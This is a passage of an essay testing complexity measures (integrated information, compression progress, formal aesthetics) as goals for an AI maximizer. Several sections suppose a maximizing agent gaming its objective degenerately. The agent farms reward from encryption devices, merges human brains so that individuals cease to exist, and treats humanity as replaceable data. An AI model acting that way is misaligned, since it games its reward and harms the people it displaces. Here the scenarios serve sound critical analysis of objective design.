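half of all the information that the machine can hold. With *n* around 10¹⁴, he estimated, its Φ would exceed any plausible upper limit for a human brain. The machine does nothing intelligent. CDs and DVDs use similar sums to correct reading errors.

Aaronson argued that a system can integrate information very well without connecting every part to every other. In an expander network, for example, each logic gate connects to only a few others, perhaps three, but any group of gates connects to a noticeably larger group. He was certain that such networks aren't conscious.

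Tononi replied in an essay, which Aaronson discusses in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted that the network would be conscious and added that it didn't need to be an expander, because a flat square grid of XOR gates, which compare bits, would also be conscious. Aaronson worked out that the Φ of a single row of gates stays below a fixed limit, while the Φ of a square grid grows with the square root of the number of gates, so a large enough grid can exceed any given Φ.

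Tononi gave several reasons to accept this. He argued that a theory of consciousness should be judged by facts rather than common sense, which once led people to believe that the Sun went round the Earth. The theory explains, for example, why people lose hardly any consciousness when surgeons remove the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons compared with the cortex's 16 billion. They lose so little because the cerebellum's neurons form separate modules with few links between them. Tononi also argued that even looking at a blank wall is an experience with a rich structure, because one sees at once which points are close together and which are left or right of others. He argued that a grid has the right connections to create such a structure for itself.

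Aaronson replied that clear cases fix what a word means before there is any theory. If a new thermometer gives a lower reading for boiling water than for ice, the thermometer is wrong. He also argued that Tononi was inconsistent. If we can't rely on common sense to tell us that a grid of gates is unconscious, we can't rely on it to tell us that the cerebellum is unconscious either, since the cerebellum might have a separate consciousness. And a rope looks just as structured as a wall, but the theory attributes consciousness to a grid of gates and not to a single row.

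The cerebellum point is the strongest of these, because it removes one of the main successes that were supposed to outweigh the strange result. The brain data also give little reason to believe that grids are conscious, since they fit rival theories that don't imply this. That weakens the reply Tononi could still make, that a theory that works for brains deserves some trust elsewhere.

### An experience of empty space

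We can judge Φ as a maximand without settling whether the grid is conscious. Barrett and colleagues, who defend Tononi's view that it is, say that an inactive grid would experience only empty space, without even time. The experience would never change, however large the grid. They conclude that the grid has only minimal consciousness despite its high Φ, and suggest describing consciousness by several quantities, such as the average of Φ over time, how much the contents vary, and how complex their structure is. The grid would score high only on the first.

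This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it gives up Φ as the single scale that a maximizer needs. Barrett and his co-authors say that the grids challenge the usefulness of Φ. Albantakis and colleagues, by contrast, think a motionless system might have an experience of "pure presence" like that of some meditators. Even somebody who values that state would probably want the universe to contain other experiences too.

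A proof from 2026 makes the maximum look simpler still. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, considers a ring of units that follow one rule: each turns on if an odd number among itself and its next two neighbours are on. If the ring has at least eight units, and their number isn't a multiple of three, the whole ring has a φₛ above 4 and every part of it scores below 4. By the exclusion rule of version 4.0, the ring is therefore a conscious subject. When all *N* units are on, Mayeux shows that

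Φ ≥ 2^⌊*N*²/8⌋ × 2^(−*N*) / (2*N*) − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 20 units this is about 27 million, and for 40 units 1.8 × 10⁴⁶. A proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step, verified the result. Since three is an odd number, units that are all on stay on, and the ring never does anything again.

The revision by Mayner and colleagues would give Mayeux's ring a φₛ of zero because the ring is deterministic, but an agent could get round this by adding a little noise. Suppose that each unit of a 20-unit ring follows the rule only 99% of the time. The new limit on φₛ then allows 0.0145 ibits per unit, or 0.29 for the ring and at most 0.28 for any smaller part. The loss from cutting the noisy ring is still much more than 0.29 ibits, so the ring's φₛ equals its limit, which is higher than any smaller part can reach. With so little noise, the ring should also keep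 most of its Φ.

An agent that maximizes Φ would therefore build enormous networks of simple, slightly unreliable gates, and it would prefer one network to many. The exponent in Mayeux's formula grows with the square of the number of units, so a ring of 40 units scores vastly higher than two rings of 20. Rings are unlikely to be the best design, since the known upper limit on Φ is far higher and researchers suspect that densely connected grids come closer to it. With either design, the theory implies that someone would exist to benefit, but that might be a single subject with nothing to perceive.

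### Joining and replacing minds

The exclusion rule makes matters worse for beings who already exist, because it could deprive them of consciousness. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness* describes a hypothetical workshop whose members communicate so intensely that the group becomes more integrated than any of them. The theory implies that only the group would then be conscious, even though its members might go on talking as before. The same could happen to a couple in love or to the United States.

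Conversation is probably much too weak a link for this. An agent that could connect brains directly might manage it, and would have a reason to whenever the combined system had a higher Φ than the separate people. Each person would cease to exist as a subject, but the agent would count the merger as a gain. Since φₛ determines which system survives and Φ measures how much consciousness it has, a merger could also, in principle, replace two rich minds with a poorer one. The agent would avoid such mergers because they lower the total, not because of what happens to the people.

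Systems that behave alike can differ greatly in Φ, so behaviour is not a reliable guide to it. Albantakis and colleagues describe three small machines that count to eight in the same way. One has a Φ of 21.01, another has 3.64, and the third splits into two systems with low scores. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports a larger gap between two computers with the same behaviour, one scoring 391.25 ibits and the other less than 6. An exact simulation of a person on an ordinary computer would have almost no value to an agent maximizing Φ, even if it remembered the person's life and begged not to be switched off. Some defenders of complexity hope that digital minds will continue human civilization, so they would have to reject this ranking or build very different computers.

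### Ten billion in agony

Even for human beings, more consciousness isn't always better. In Tegmark's comparison of ten billion people in agony with nine billion happy ones, the suffering world scores 11% higher if everyone has about the same Φ. An agent could raise the score by adding people in agony, and if pain made experiences more intricate, it would have a reason to hurt the happy people too.

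The theory separates the quantity of an experience, Φ, from its quality. The pattern of causes, effects and relations is meant to explain what the experience is like. Pleasure and pain would have to lie somewhere in that pattern, but adding up its parts removes the difference between them. Φ is never negative, so no experience can lower the total. Albantakis and colleagues don't count emotion among the essential features of experience, since people can imagine experiences without any mood. A being could then have a very high Φ and not care whether it went on existing. Barrett and colleagues doubt that the theory can capture the capacity for suffering.

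Φ is also difficult to interpret as a quantity. Pautz (2015), in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of*, considers a simple grid with ten times the Φ of a human brain, which on the theory has ten times the "amount" of consciousness. People understand what it means for a pain to last ten times as long or a picture to contain ten times as many details, but it is much less clear what would be ten times greater in the grid's experience of empty space, or why that should make the grid worth ten people.

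Tononi and his co-authors do not draw this moral conclusion in their account of version 4.0. They suggest that the theory could help to judge whether animals and computers are conscious and whether people have free will, which is different from ranking lives by Φ. Barrett and colleagues come closer to ethics. They propose the term "proto-consciousness" for the very simple systems that the theory finds throughout matter, and note that this might calm fears of granting moral rights too widely. Their suggestion would require a certain level of consciousness for rights, but it would not imply that beings far above that level matter more.

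A defender could try to keep the maximand by using the pattern to tell good experiences from bad ones and counting the Φ of the bad ones as negative. Nobody yet knows which patterns correspond to pleasure or pain. If somebody found out, the agent would be maximizing happiness much as classical utilitarians recommend, and Φ would serve only to weigh one experience against another.

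## Compression progress and curiosity

Integrated information depends on how a system is wired, so even a grid that never changes can have a lot of it. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity, the reward depends on learning instead. An observer stores everything it perceives and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode the record. Whenever it finds one, it receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved, which Schmidhuber calls compression progress.

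Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, compares an old compressor *p* with an improved one *q*. If C(*p*, *h*) is the number of bits that *p* needs to encode the observer's history *h*, the simplest version of the reward is

r = C(*p*, *h*) − C(*q*, *h*).

Suppose an observer has recorded 1,000 binary digits, made up of 250 copies of the block 0110 in a row. Stored digit by digit, they take 1,000 bits. When the observer notices the repetition, the block takes 4 bits, the number 250 takes 8, and the instruction to repeat might take 50. The new description is then 62 bits long, and the reward is the 938 bits saved. A thousand coin tosses yield no reward because they take about 1,000 bits however long the observer studies them. A thousand zeros also yield no reward if the observer already knows how to describe a run of zeros.

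Like logical depth, this measure can rank the digits of pi above both a string of zeros and a series of coin tosses. Someone who has stored a million binary digits of pi and then discovers a formula for them saves almost a million bits, while someone who already knew the formula saves nothing. The score therefore depends on what the observer knows at the time, and is not a property of the string alone. A civilization that had finished physics would get no more reward from studying physics, however much it knew.

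### Apples, songs and jokes

Schmidhuber thinks that compression progress explains science, art and humour. Newton's law of gravity shortens the description of every recorded fall of an apple, and Einstein's theory saves more bits by explaining where Newton's predictions go wrong. The best song to choose next has an unfamiliar pattern that the listener can learn quickly, which rules out both a song they have just heard ten times and one whose rhythm and harmonies are completely strange to them. Jokes connect familiar ideas through a regularity that the audience had not noticed, which makes the whole shorter to describe than its parts. When Schmidhuber learned to juggle three balls, he saw himself grinning in the mirror each time he improved, and he attributes the grin to the same reward.

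These are illustrations, and Schmidhuber proposed experiments to test whether people's enjoyment peaks when their predictions are improving fastest. The evidence is better for curiosity than for art. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) cites 2021 research which found that people track their own learning progress as they explore. A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), live-blogging one of Schmidhuber's talks, objected that most creative work does the opposite of simplifying. People who admire Jackson Pollock's *Autumn Rhythm* enjoy the painting itself, not a simple equation that might underlie it. Schmidhuber allows that viewers may compress what they see without being aware of it, which answers the objection but makes his claim about art very hard to test.

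### The noisy television

Schmidhuber's first curious machines, in 1990, received a reward whenever their predictions were wrong, on the assumption that a wrong prediction shows there is something left to learn. This reward fails if the agent finds a television showing static. Nobody can predict the next frame, so the prediction error stays high and the agent keeps watching.

Burda and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested this thought experiment by putting a television in a virtual maze and letting the agent change the channel. Agents rewarded for prediction error then took far longer to learn the way to the goal, although some eventually reached it.

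A companion paper, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), lists four causes of prediction error: too little experience, real randomness, a model that is too simple or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find the best model. Only the first is a good reason to explore. An agent rewarded for prediction error would be drawn to coin flips, as it is to static, because it can't learn to predict them.

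Rewarding an agent for reducing its prediction error, rather than for the error itself, removes the attraction of noise. An agent that has watched static for an hour predicts the next frame as badly as it did at the start, so it gets no reward. Schmidhuber made this change in 1991. The practical difficulty is estimating progress before the agent has wasted most of its time on noise.

Hou and colleagues use two neural networks to reward an agent for improving its predictions. One predicts the next observation, and the other estimates what the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is that estimate minus the actual error after the update. They tested the method on a simulated car in a valley, with an extra action that replaced the car's true position and speed with random numbers. The noise reduced the share of possible states that their agent visited from 77%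 to 67%. Six rival methods lost between a third and 86% of their coverage, though four of them had explored more than the new method when there was no noise. In a three-room maze, the new method also explored more than its rivals when one wall showed random pixels.

Progress is now a standard part of the definition of curiosity. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) identifies four features of curiosity in the computational literature: a model that can learn to predict the environment, updates to that model from current experience, a reward for the system's own improvement, and action selection that takes that reward into account.

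### A terabyte of zeros

Static is the easy case because it contains nothing to learn. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a harder case to Schmidhuber, in which somebody builds a device that encrypts a regular stream of digits, shows the result to the agent, and then reveals the key. Yudkowsky recalls the suggestion in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a talk he gave in 2016.

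Suppose the device picks a random 256-bit key and uses it to encrypt a terabyte of zeros. The output looks random to the agent, which needs 8 trillion bits to store it. Then the device reveals the key. The agent can now replace the terabyte with the key, the decryption program and a note that the original was all zeros. Together these might take a few thousand bits, so the agent saves almost 8 trillion bits.

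An agent that learned to compress the library of a million books perfectly would save 3.5 trillion bits, but only once. The device offers more than twice that saving in every round. If it produces a gigabyte per second, a round takes about 17 minutes, and a year of rounds yields about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits. The keys for the whole year fit into one megabyte, so storage is not an obstacle.

The device itself has to choose the key, because if the agent had chosen it, the key would already be in the agent's history and the encrypted stream would never have looked random.

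Adding up the rewards shows why this trick works so well. When the agent improves its compressor, the reward is the fall in the length of the record. Over a lifetime, the total is therefore

total reward = bits needed when the observations arrived − bits needed at the end.

The number of bits needed to encode the observations, both before and after learning, is high for static and low for a dark room, so total compression progress is close to zero in both cases. Progress is greatest for observations that look completely random at first but turn out to contain almost no information. Encrypted zeros fit this description nearly perfectly. A new novel offers a fluent reader little progress, because the reader needs about one bit per letter before reading it and only slightly less afterwards.

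The same formula limits the total reward, because compressing observations can't save more bits than they took up. Schmidhuber estimates that a human life lasts at most about 3 × 10⁹ seconds and that the brain could store 10⁵ bits of sensory input per second, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ bits. A lifetime of science, music and jokes therefore couldn't earn more reward than 38 rounds with the device.

An agent that maximized compression progress would therefore build as many of these devices as it could, along with sensors to read them. Schmidhuber counts data as interesting only if they contain regularities nobody has noticed yet. The agent would repeatedly discover that the hidden message was a row of zeros. This maximum is degenerate because it lacks the science and art that made the measure attractive.

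The calculation treats the compressor as a program that reprints one particular history, so each new key lets the agent shorten that program. But Schmidhuber's compressor can also be a general method, such as a trained neural network. After a few rounds, the network might learn to look for a key later in the record. It could then compress the next terabyte without improving, and the reward would be zero. The device would have to vary the trick, for instance by switching to another cipher or hiding the key somewhere new. This makes the trick harder to repeat, but it doesn't make books any more rewarding for the agent.

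### When computing time is free

In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) describes a similar counterexample by Steve Rayhawk and works out when it applies. A pseudorandom generator expands a secret seed of *n* bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits, so a 43-bit seed produces more than a terabyte. An agent that can't guess the seed stores the whole sequence, then frees nearly all of that space when it learns the seed.

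The trick fails if computing time is not counted. The agent can store the start of the sequence and a program that tries every seed until one reproduces that start, then prints the rest. Together they are about as short as a program that contains the seed, so learning the seed does not improve compression.

Schmidhuber also suggests a measure that charges for time:

C = program length + log₂(running time).

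Doubling the running time then adds one bit. Trying every seed takes roughly *n* times as long as running the generator once, so learning the seed saves only about log₂ *n* bits, or between five and six for a 43-bit seed. For the encrypted terabyte, searching all the keys takes about 256 bits of running time and decrypting with a known key takes about 43, so the reward falls from 8 trillion bits to roughly 200.

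This answer is incomplete because no real agent could find out that the search program works without running the search. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, so a computer that tried a billion billion per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years. Until the device reveals the key, any real agent has to treat the terabyte as noise. As Looks points out, Schmidhuber's principle is meant for agents that can't search every seed. An agent with unlimited computing power would always have the shortest description already, so it could never improve its compressor and would have nothing to be curious about.

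Looks proposes weighting the data instead, so that progress on books or pictures of human faces would count but progress on pseudorandom sequences would not. He thinks people do something like this, since even music and mathematics grow out of experiences that matter to them for other reasons. The weighted principle is a more plausible account of human curiosity, though Looks admits it is less elegant. It also no longer makes compression progress the source of value, because somebody has to decide that faces matter before learning about them counts. And a device could encrypt a million copies of the same portrait, so whoever sets the weights would have to decide whether decrypting them counts as learning about faces.

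Another option is to ignore data from machines that the agent has built. This would rule out the device, but also telescopes and particle accelerators. Schmidhuber counts experiments with such instruments among the best examples of curiosity, since physicists design these experiments to produce data governed by laws that nobody knows yet.

### What Schmidhuber claims

Schmidhuber's published work mostly supports the defence that he was explaining curiosity, not planning the future of the universe. Schmidhuber (2010) presents the principle as the mechanism that already drives scientists, artists and comedians. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, he writes that the real goal of many thinking systems is to solve problems set from outside, and he adds the curiosity reward to the reward for solving them. He assumes that compressing the history "is good and should be done", but says he is leaving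 aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

Arbital's entry *unforeseen maximum* attributes a stronger claim to Schmidhuber's 2009 talk, that compression progress is the most moral goal for an AI. Yudkowsky similarly remembers Schmidhuber offering the "one true utility function". The New Atlantis covered the same talk and reported his remarks on music, art and humour, but no moral claim. He may well have made one, in the talk or in answer to questions, but the evidence for it comes from his critics, and the paper of the same period does not argue for it.

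The encryption example refutes compression progress as a maximand, but it is a much weaker objection to using compression progress as an exploration method. An engineer might add a small curiosity bonus to a robot's main reward to help it find the exit of a maze. If the robot gets stuck in front of an encryption device, the engineer can turn the device off or lower the bonus without giving up that goal.

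### Predicting what will be interesting

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) develop the idea further in *Position*. They note that compression progress measures only what an observer has already learned, but an AI that chooses its own tasks needs to know beforehand which of them will teach it something. They therefore define interestingness as a forecast of future compression progress, and ask whether past progress is a good basis for the forecast.

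How much an observer can expect to gain from studying a string further depends on how the string was produced. If random typing or a randomly typed program produced it, the expected gain shrinks exponentially as the search continues without a new breakthrough. If the world strongly favours strings that fast programs can produce, the observer should expect no further breakthrough. These results measure effort on an idealized scale that no physical computer could follow, so they show that such forecasts are possible in principle but don't provide a practical way to make them.

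Herrmann and Schmidhuber hope for environments that keep yielding discoveries at every scale, as weather and living things seem to. They warn that artificial data may lack this richness and allow some early progress but little afterwards. An encrypted terabyte is an extreme case because it contains only one discovery. However, an agent that forecasts its progress correctly would still choose the device, because it can expect to save another 8 trillion bits every 17 minutes. The device could even imitate a richer world by revealing one key for a small part of the stream, another for a larger part, and so on. Excluding the device would require valuing the kind of discovery as well as the number of bits it saves.

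Herrmann and Schmidhuber also argue against relying on human judgements of what is interesting. A task that teaches a person a lot may teach an AI very little, because the two learn differently and know different things. This is a sensible point about training, but it also suggests that a curious AI may not share human interests.

### Would a curious machine keep people?

Elon Musk has made that expectation part of a plan for AI safety. When he launched his company xAI in July 2023, he argued that the safest AI would be as curious as possible and try to understand the universe. He said such an AI would want to keep humanity because a world with people is much more interesting than one without them, and he compared Earth with Mars, which is mostly rocks. In later interviews he has said that an AI should care about truth and beauty as well as curiosity.

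Musk's argument differs from a complexity axiology because he already values humanity and predicts that a curious machine would protect it. The argument therefore depends on whether that prediction is right. It is somewhat plausible, since people keep producing new languages, technologies and conflicts, and an agent that wiped them out would lose a source of data it could not easily replace. Similarly, biologists who want to understand a rare species usually try to keep it alive.

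But the comparison with Mars includes only two options. An agent that can rearrange matter would compare humanity with everything else it could make from the same atoms and energy. Critics of Musk's plan have pointed out that people may be more interesting than rocks without being the most interesting thing possible. If saved bits measure interest, the encryption device scores higher than people do. On a richer measure, the highest scores might go to artificial societies the agent designed to surprise itself, or to people altered to behave in ways nobody has seen before.

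Even if the agent keeps people, it may not treat them well. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), observes that scientists have sometimes built comfortable colonies for rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to other experiments, including ones that measured how long rats swim before they drown. Human happiness might likewise interest a curious machine only for a while. On Schmidhuber's theory, the machine would lose interest because a pattern stops earning reward as soon as the observer has learned it.

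A supporter of the plan could reply that experiments spoil the data, so a machine trying to learn how civilizations naturally develop would leave ours alone. That is possible, and it would be much better than extinction. But the machine would then also let our epidemics run their course, as a researcher does when studying a wild population without interfering.

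## Formal measures of beauty

Schmidhuber's theory of art is hard to test, but psychologists have been testing simpler formulas for beauty on volunteers for almost a century. This is the longest-running comparison in any field between people's preferences and formulas that link order and complexity to value.

The idea behind the formulas goes back to the philosopher Francis Hutcheson, who in the 1720s located beauty in "uniformity amidst variety". He ranked the square above other rectangles because their unequal sides make them less uniform, as *Uniformity, Variety, and the Beauty of Polygons* explains. Among regular polygons, he preferred those with more sides because they have more variety. His rule can't serve as a formula because it doesn't specify how much uniformity makes up for a loss of variety.

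### Birkhoff's ratio

The American mathematician George David Birkhoff proposed the first well-known formula in his 1933 book *Aesthetic Measure*:

M = O/C,

where O is an object's order and C its complexity. He reasoned that perceiving a complex object takes effort and that the order we find in it rewards the effort. M is therefore the reward per unit of effort.

Douchová (2015), in *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure*, sets out how he scored polygons. C is the number of straight lines on which the edges lie, and order is

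O = V + E + R + HV − F.

V is 1 if the left half mirrors the right, and E is 1 if the figure looks well balanced. R adds up to 3 points for rotational symmetry, and HV adds up to 2 for edges that follow a grid, ideally a horizontal and vertical one. F subtracts up to 2 points for faults such as very sharp angles.

An upright square gets 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 − 0 = 6 points for order. Its edges lie on four lines, so M is 6/4, or 1.5. A six-pointed star standing on one point also gets 6 points for order (1 + 1 + 3 + 1 − 0), but its edges lie on six lines, so M is 1.

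The upright square has the highest M of any polygon. Order can't exceed 7, so a figure on five or more lines scores at most 7/5, or 1.4. Triangles score at most 7/6, and every other figure on four lines scores 1.25 or less. A designer who maximized M would therefore use only upright squares. This maximum is degenerate, because Birkhoff wanted to explain the appeal of melodies, vases and poems, and a square has hardly any of the variety that makes them interesting.

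Birkhoff noticed the result and warned that such mathematics "becomes a mere game if carried too far". He also meant the formula to compare objects only "within each class" (quoted in a 1934 review, *Birkhoff on Aesthetic Measure*), so it can compare a vase with other vases but not with a sonnet. This limit is sensible for a theory of taste, but it rules the formula out as a maximand.

Birkhoff's formula did badly even within a single class of objects. In the 1930s and 1940s, psychologists asked volunteers which polygons and other objects they preferred, and according to Douchová none of the results supported the formula. She adds that these studies measured personal preference, whereas Birkhoff wanted to measure a quality of the object itself, so they may not be a fair test. Later evidence also goes against dividing by complexity. In the experiments of *Aesthetic Preference for Polygon Shape*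 (2015), people found polygons more attractive if they had longer outlines or more concavities.

### Multiplying instead of dividing

The psychologist Hans Eysenck drew the opposite conclusion from people's rankings of polygons in the early 1940s. Complexity seemed to add to a figure's appeal, so he proposed multiplying:

M = O × C.

The table applies both formulas to Birkhoff's own scores for order and complexity.

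| Polygon | Order | Complexity | Birkhoff's O/C | Eysenck's O × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright square | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 24 |
| Rectangle | 5 | 4 | 1.25 | 20 |
| Equilateral triangle | 3.5 | 3 | 1.17 | 10.5 |
| Six-pointed star | 6 | 6 | 1 | 36 |
| Regular polygon with 1,000 sides | 3 | 1,000 | 0.003 | 3,000 |

Eysenck's product, O × C, ranks the star above the square, which seems an improvement. But it has no maximum, because adding sides to a regular polygon raises C without lowering O below 3. Polygons with 1,000 and 2,000 sides both look like circles, yet the second scores twice as high. Eysenck was fitting people's preferences among ordinary figures, so this problem doesn't count against his findings, only against extending the formula beyond such figures.

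In the 1950s and 1960s the German philosopher Max Bense founded information aesthetics, which kept Birkhoff's ratio of order to complexity but drew on Shannon's information theory. Abraham Moles, a French information theorist, preferred to multiply the two, measuring order as redundancy and complexity as entropy. If redundancy is the fraction by which entropy falls short of its maximum, his product has the same weakness as Feldman and Crutchfield's repaired formula, since half-random noise gets the top score.

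Recent studies give mixed support to the idea that order and complexity both add to beauty. Van Geert and Wagemans (2026), in *Linking appreciation for order and complexity in natural images*, showed 249 students 505 pairs of images, including paintings, natural scenes and abstract patterns. The images in each pair differed in either perceived order or perceived complexity, but not both. Students generally preferred the more ordered image, and also the more complex one, except among textures. This fits Eysenck's product of order and complexity, but it would fit a sum equally well.

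*Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025), however, reports almost no correlation (−0.002) between one measure of complexity and average ratings among images that the researchers had not altered. Across its whole database, which included images made deliberately uglier or more beautiful, images with more left-right symmetry tended to receive lower ratings (a correlation of −0.34). Symmetry is only one kind of order, but it is the kind that most directly raises a score under Birkhoff's formula.

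### Berlyne's curve

In *Aesthetics and Psychobiology* (1971), the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed a theory of why people might like moderate complexity. Novel, surprising or complex things raise arousal, the general level of alertness. Berlyne supposed that arousal activates two systems in the brain. One produces pleasure and responds to small increases. The other produces displeasure and responds only to larger increases, but eventually outweighs the first. Liking is the difference between the two, so it rises with complexity, peaks and then falls, in an inverted U. A single repeated note hardly arouses listeners, while a stream of random notes arouses them too much. The shape is also known as the Wundt curve, because Wilhelm Wundt proposed it in 1874 for the intensity of simple sensations such as light.

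Another possible mechanism involves the energy used in seeing rather than displeasure. *Less is more* (2025) used an image-recognition network to estimate how much effort the visual system needs to process each of 4,914 images, and found that people tended to like the images that needed less. If this were the only factor, a blank wall would be the most enjoyable sight. The paper therefore suggests that people also need a minimum of stimulation, and that the balance between saving energy and getting enough stimulation may produce Berlyne's curve.

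### Evidence for a peak

The most favourable summary of the evidence concerns music. Chmiel and Schubert (2017), in *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, sorted 57 studies from 115 years of research, most of them on complexity or familiarity. They judged 50 compatible with an inverted U, five mixed and two incompatible. However, they also counted a study as compatible if its results matched only a segment of the curve. A study in which liking rose with complexity, for instance, might have used only fairly simple music and so covered only the left half. That may well be true of a particular study, but a theory is difficult to refute if rising, falling and humped results all count as compatible with it. By a stricter count, only 15 of the 57 studies found an inverted U.

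Results for images vary more. A review by Van Geert and Wagemans (2018), *Order, Complexity, and Aesthetic Appreciation*, cites findings that liking peaked at medium complexity for drawings of house facades but rose steadily with complexity for snowflakes. For solid objects, some studies found that people liked medium complexity least.

Even when average liking peaks at intermediate complexity, that curve may not describe many individuals. In *Liking versus Complexity* (Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier, 2016), 30 people rated how much they liked 144 grey patterns, then rated the patterns' complexity in a second round. On average, liking followed an inverted U. But when the researchers grouped participants by their liking ratings, two groups fitted best. Twenty people liked patterns less the more complex they were (a correlation of −0.79), and the other ten liked them more (0.87). The two groups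 agreed about which patterns were complex.

Güçlütürk and her co-authors conclude that the inverted-U curve can be an artefact of averaging. This is slightly too strong. The average of two straight lines is also a straight line, so the hump must come partly from a bend in the groups' own preferences. The sample was also small, and sorting people by their ratings is bound to exaggerate the contrast between groups. Still, a model with two straight lines explained the data much better than a single curve, so the average ratings poorly represented most viewers' preferences.

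The newest experiments find that some kinds of behaviour peak at intermediate complexity and others do not. In *Preferences for pitch sequence complexity are consistent with an inverted U-shape* (Bellmann, Hoeschele and colleagues, 2026), 32 people and 12 budgerigars chose between sounds by where they stood or perched. One sound repeated the same ten-note pattern, one switched to a new pattern after every four repetitions, and one was random. Of the three sounds, both species stayed longest with the changing patterns, though the birds stayed even longer with silence. The human averages were close, at 6.3 seconds per visit for the changing patterns, 6.1 for random notes and 5.5 for the fixed pattern. People later rated all three sounds about equally likeable. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what holds attention than about what people find beautiful.

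The kind of complexity also matters within a single piece of music. In *The pleasurable urge to move to music* (2025), 148 listeners got the most pleasure from rhythms of medium complexity, but the relationship between harmonic complexity and pleasure was closer to a straight line. People also don't seem to prefer the same level of complexity in different kinds of pictures. In the 2026 study by Van Geert and Wagemans, students' taste for complexity in one set of images correlated only weakly with their taste in another, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.34.

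### A peak that moves

Where liking peaks at some level of complexity, that level depends on the listener's history. *Music and awe* (2026) describes an experiment in which non-musicians liked simple chords best, while musicians tended to prefer more complex ones. Training may not fully explain this difference, since people who enjoy complex harmony are perhaps more likely to become musicians.

Playing people the same music repeatedly tests the effect of experience more directly. If practice makes music easier to follow, people should come to like complex pieces more and simple ones less. Madison and Schiölde (2017), in *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, found that people came to like simple pieces more too. Chmiel and Schubert, in *Unusualness as a predictor of music preference*, played five pieces ten times each to 94 people over three weeks.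 Liking rose steadily with familiarity but still followed an inverted U for complexity. But the same researchers report in *Emptying rooms* that studies of extreme music have tended to find that it stays unpopular however often people hear it.

These findings make a poor basis for a maximand, even if Berlyne was right. On his theory a tune can be too complex, so more complexity is not always better. There is also no single ideal level for the whole universe, because the ideal depends on the listener and the time. If an agent gave every participant in the grey-pattern experiment a pattern of medium complexity, most would have preferred a simpler or more complex one. In a galaxy without listeners, an agent could not derive a target from the curve.

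The agent could maximize liking instead, but then complexity would be only one means among several. It could play people the same few songs until they grew fond of them, or train them to enjoy whatever was easiest to produce. Someone who objects to this cares about more than the number of pleasant experiences, and Berlyne's curve doesn't show what else matters.

### Better measures of order and complexity

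A defender of formal aesthetics can answer that researchers have measured the wrong things. Van Geert and Wagemans list more than twenty objective measures of visual complexity, from the size of a compressed file to the number of corners. In 2010, Nadal, Munar and colleagues reviewed the conflicting results and attributed them to differences in the images and in how researchers defined and measured complexity. In their own preliminary data, liking rose with the number and variety of elements but peaked at intermediate levels of asymmetry. Mixing these kinds of complexity could easily produce a confusing literature even if liking followed a simple law for each.

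*Multiscale structural complexity as a quantitative measure of visual complexity* notes that most studies measure the amount of information in an image, while people may have in mind something closer to effective complexity, which leaves out random detail. It suggests repeating the old studies with such a measure to see whether people still prefer moderately complex images. If liking rose steadily with effective complexity, people would only have seemed to prefer the middle because the images that scored highest on the old measures were nearly random.

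The evidence does not rule out a formula for beauty, but the choice of measure clearly matters. In *Contributions of statistical regularity and image complexity to rapid aesthetic evaluation* (2026), images with more fractal complexity, meaning intricate detail at many scales, got higher ratings, while images with more edges got lower ones. But the strongest predictor of ratings was how typical an image was of its kind, such as an object seen from its usual angle, and what counts as typical depends on what viewers have seen before.

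Describing the observer more fully often improves predictions. In a 2019 experiment by Vincent Cheung and colleagues, listeners enjoyed surprising chords when they had been fairly sure what would come next, and unsurprising chords when they had been unsure. Beim Graben (2025), in *Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal*, models this by how each chord changes a listener's beliefs. A score based on the chord alone would miss this effect. Many computer scientists now train neural networks on human ratings of photographs instead of writing formulas. *Special and General Computational Aesthetics* (2026) notes that the performance of such models still depends on who did the rating.

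Even if some measure of effective complexity rose with how much people liked a picture in every experiment, the experiments would cover only pictures that people can take in. An agent maximizing the measure could keep adding arbitrary rules to a picture, as it could to an invented grammar, long after viewers had stopped noticing them.

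## How complexity depends on the observer

It is no surprise that the best level of complexity in a piece of music depends on the listener. Formulas from computer science and physics seem to offer something firmer, a score that is the same for everyone. But before anyone can apply such a formula to the world, somebody has to make up to three choices that physics doesn't obviously settle:

- the reference machine, which is the universal computer whose programs count as descriptions;
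- the coarse-graining and encoding, which turn a piece of matter into a string of data;
- the ensemble, which is the collection of similar objects that determines which features of an object count as regular and which as random.

### The reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of a string's shortest program, and a program written for one machine usually doesn't run on another. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two suitable universal machines U and V, there is a constant *c* such that

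|K_U(*x*) − K_V(*x*)| ≤ *c* for every string *x*.

In the proof, U imitates V by reading a program that begins with V's number in the list of all machines. In Bédard's version, a number with *n* binary digits adds 2*n* + 1 bits, because the program must also mark where the number ends. If V's number has 500 binary digits, every program for V becomes a program for U that is 1,001 bits longer. The same argument works in the other direction, and *c* is the larger of the two additions. The theorem covers only machines that read programs efficiently. It doesn't apply to a universal machine Bédard mentions that reads programs as rows of tally marks, where a 20-bit program would need more than a million marks.

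For any two universal machines, a single constant bounds the difference in complexity for every string, however long, but that constant can be very large for some pairs of machines. Markus Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives a drastic example. Suppose *s* is the result of a million coin tosses, and a machine prints *s* when its input is the single bit 0. If the input starts with 1, the machine drops that bit and runs the rest on an ordinary universal machine, so it is universal too. Its scores differ from the ordinary machine's as follows.

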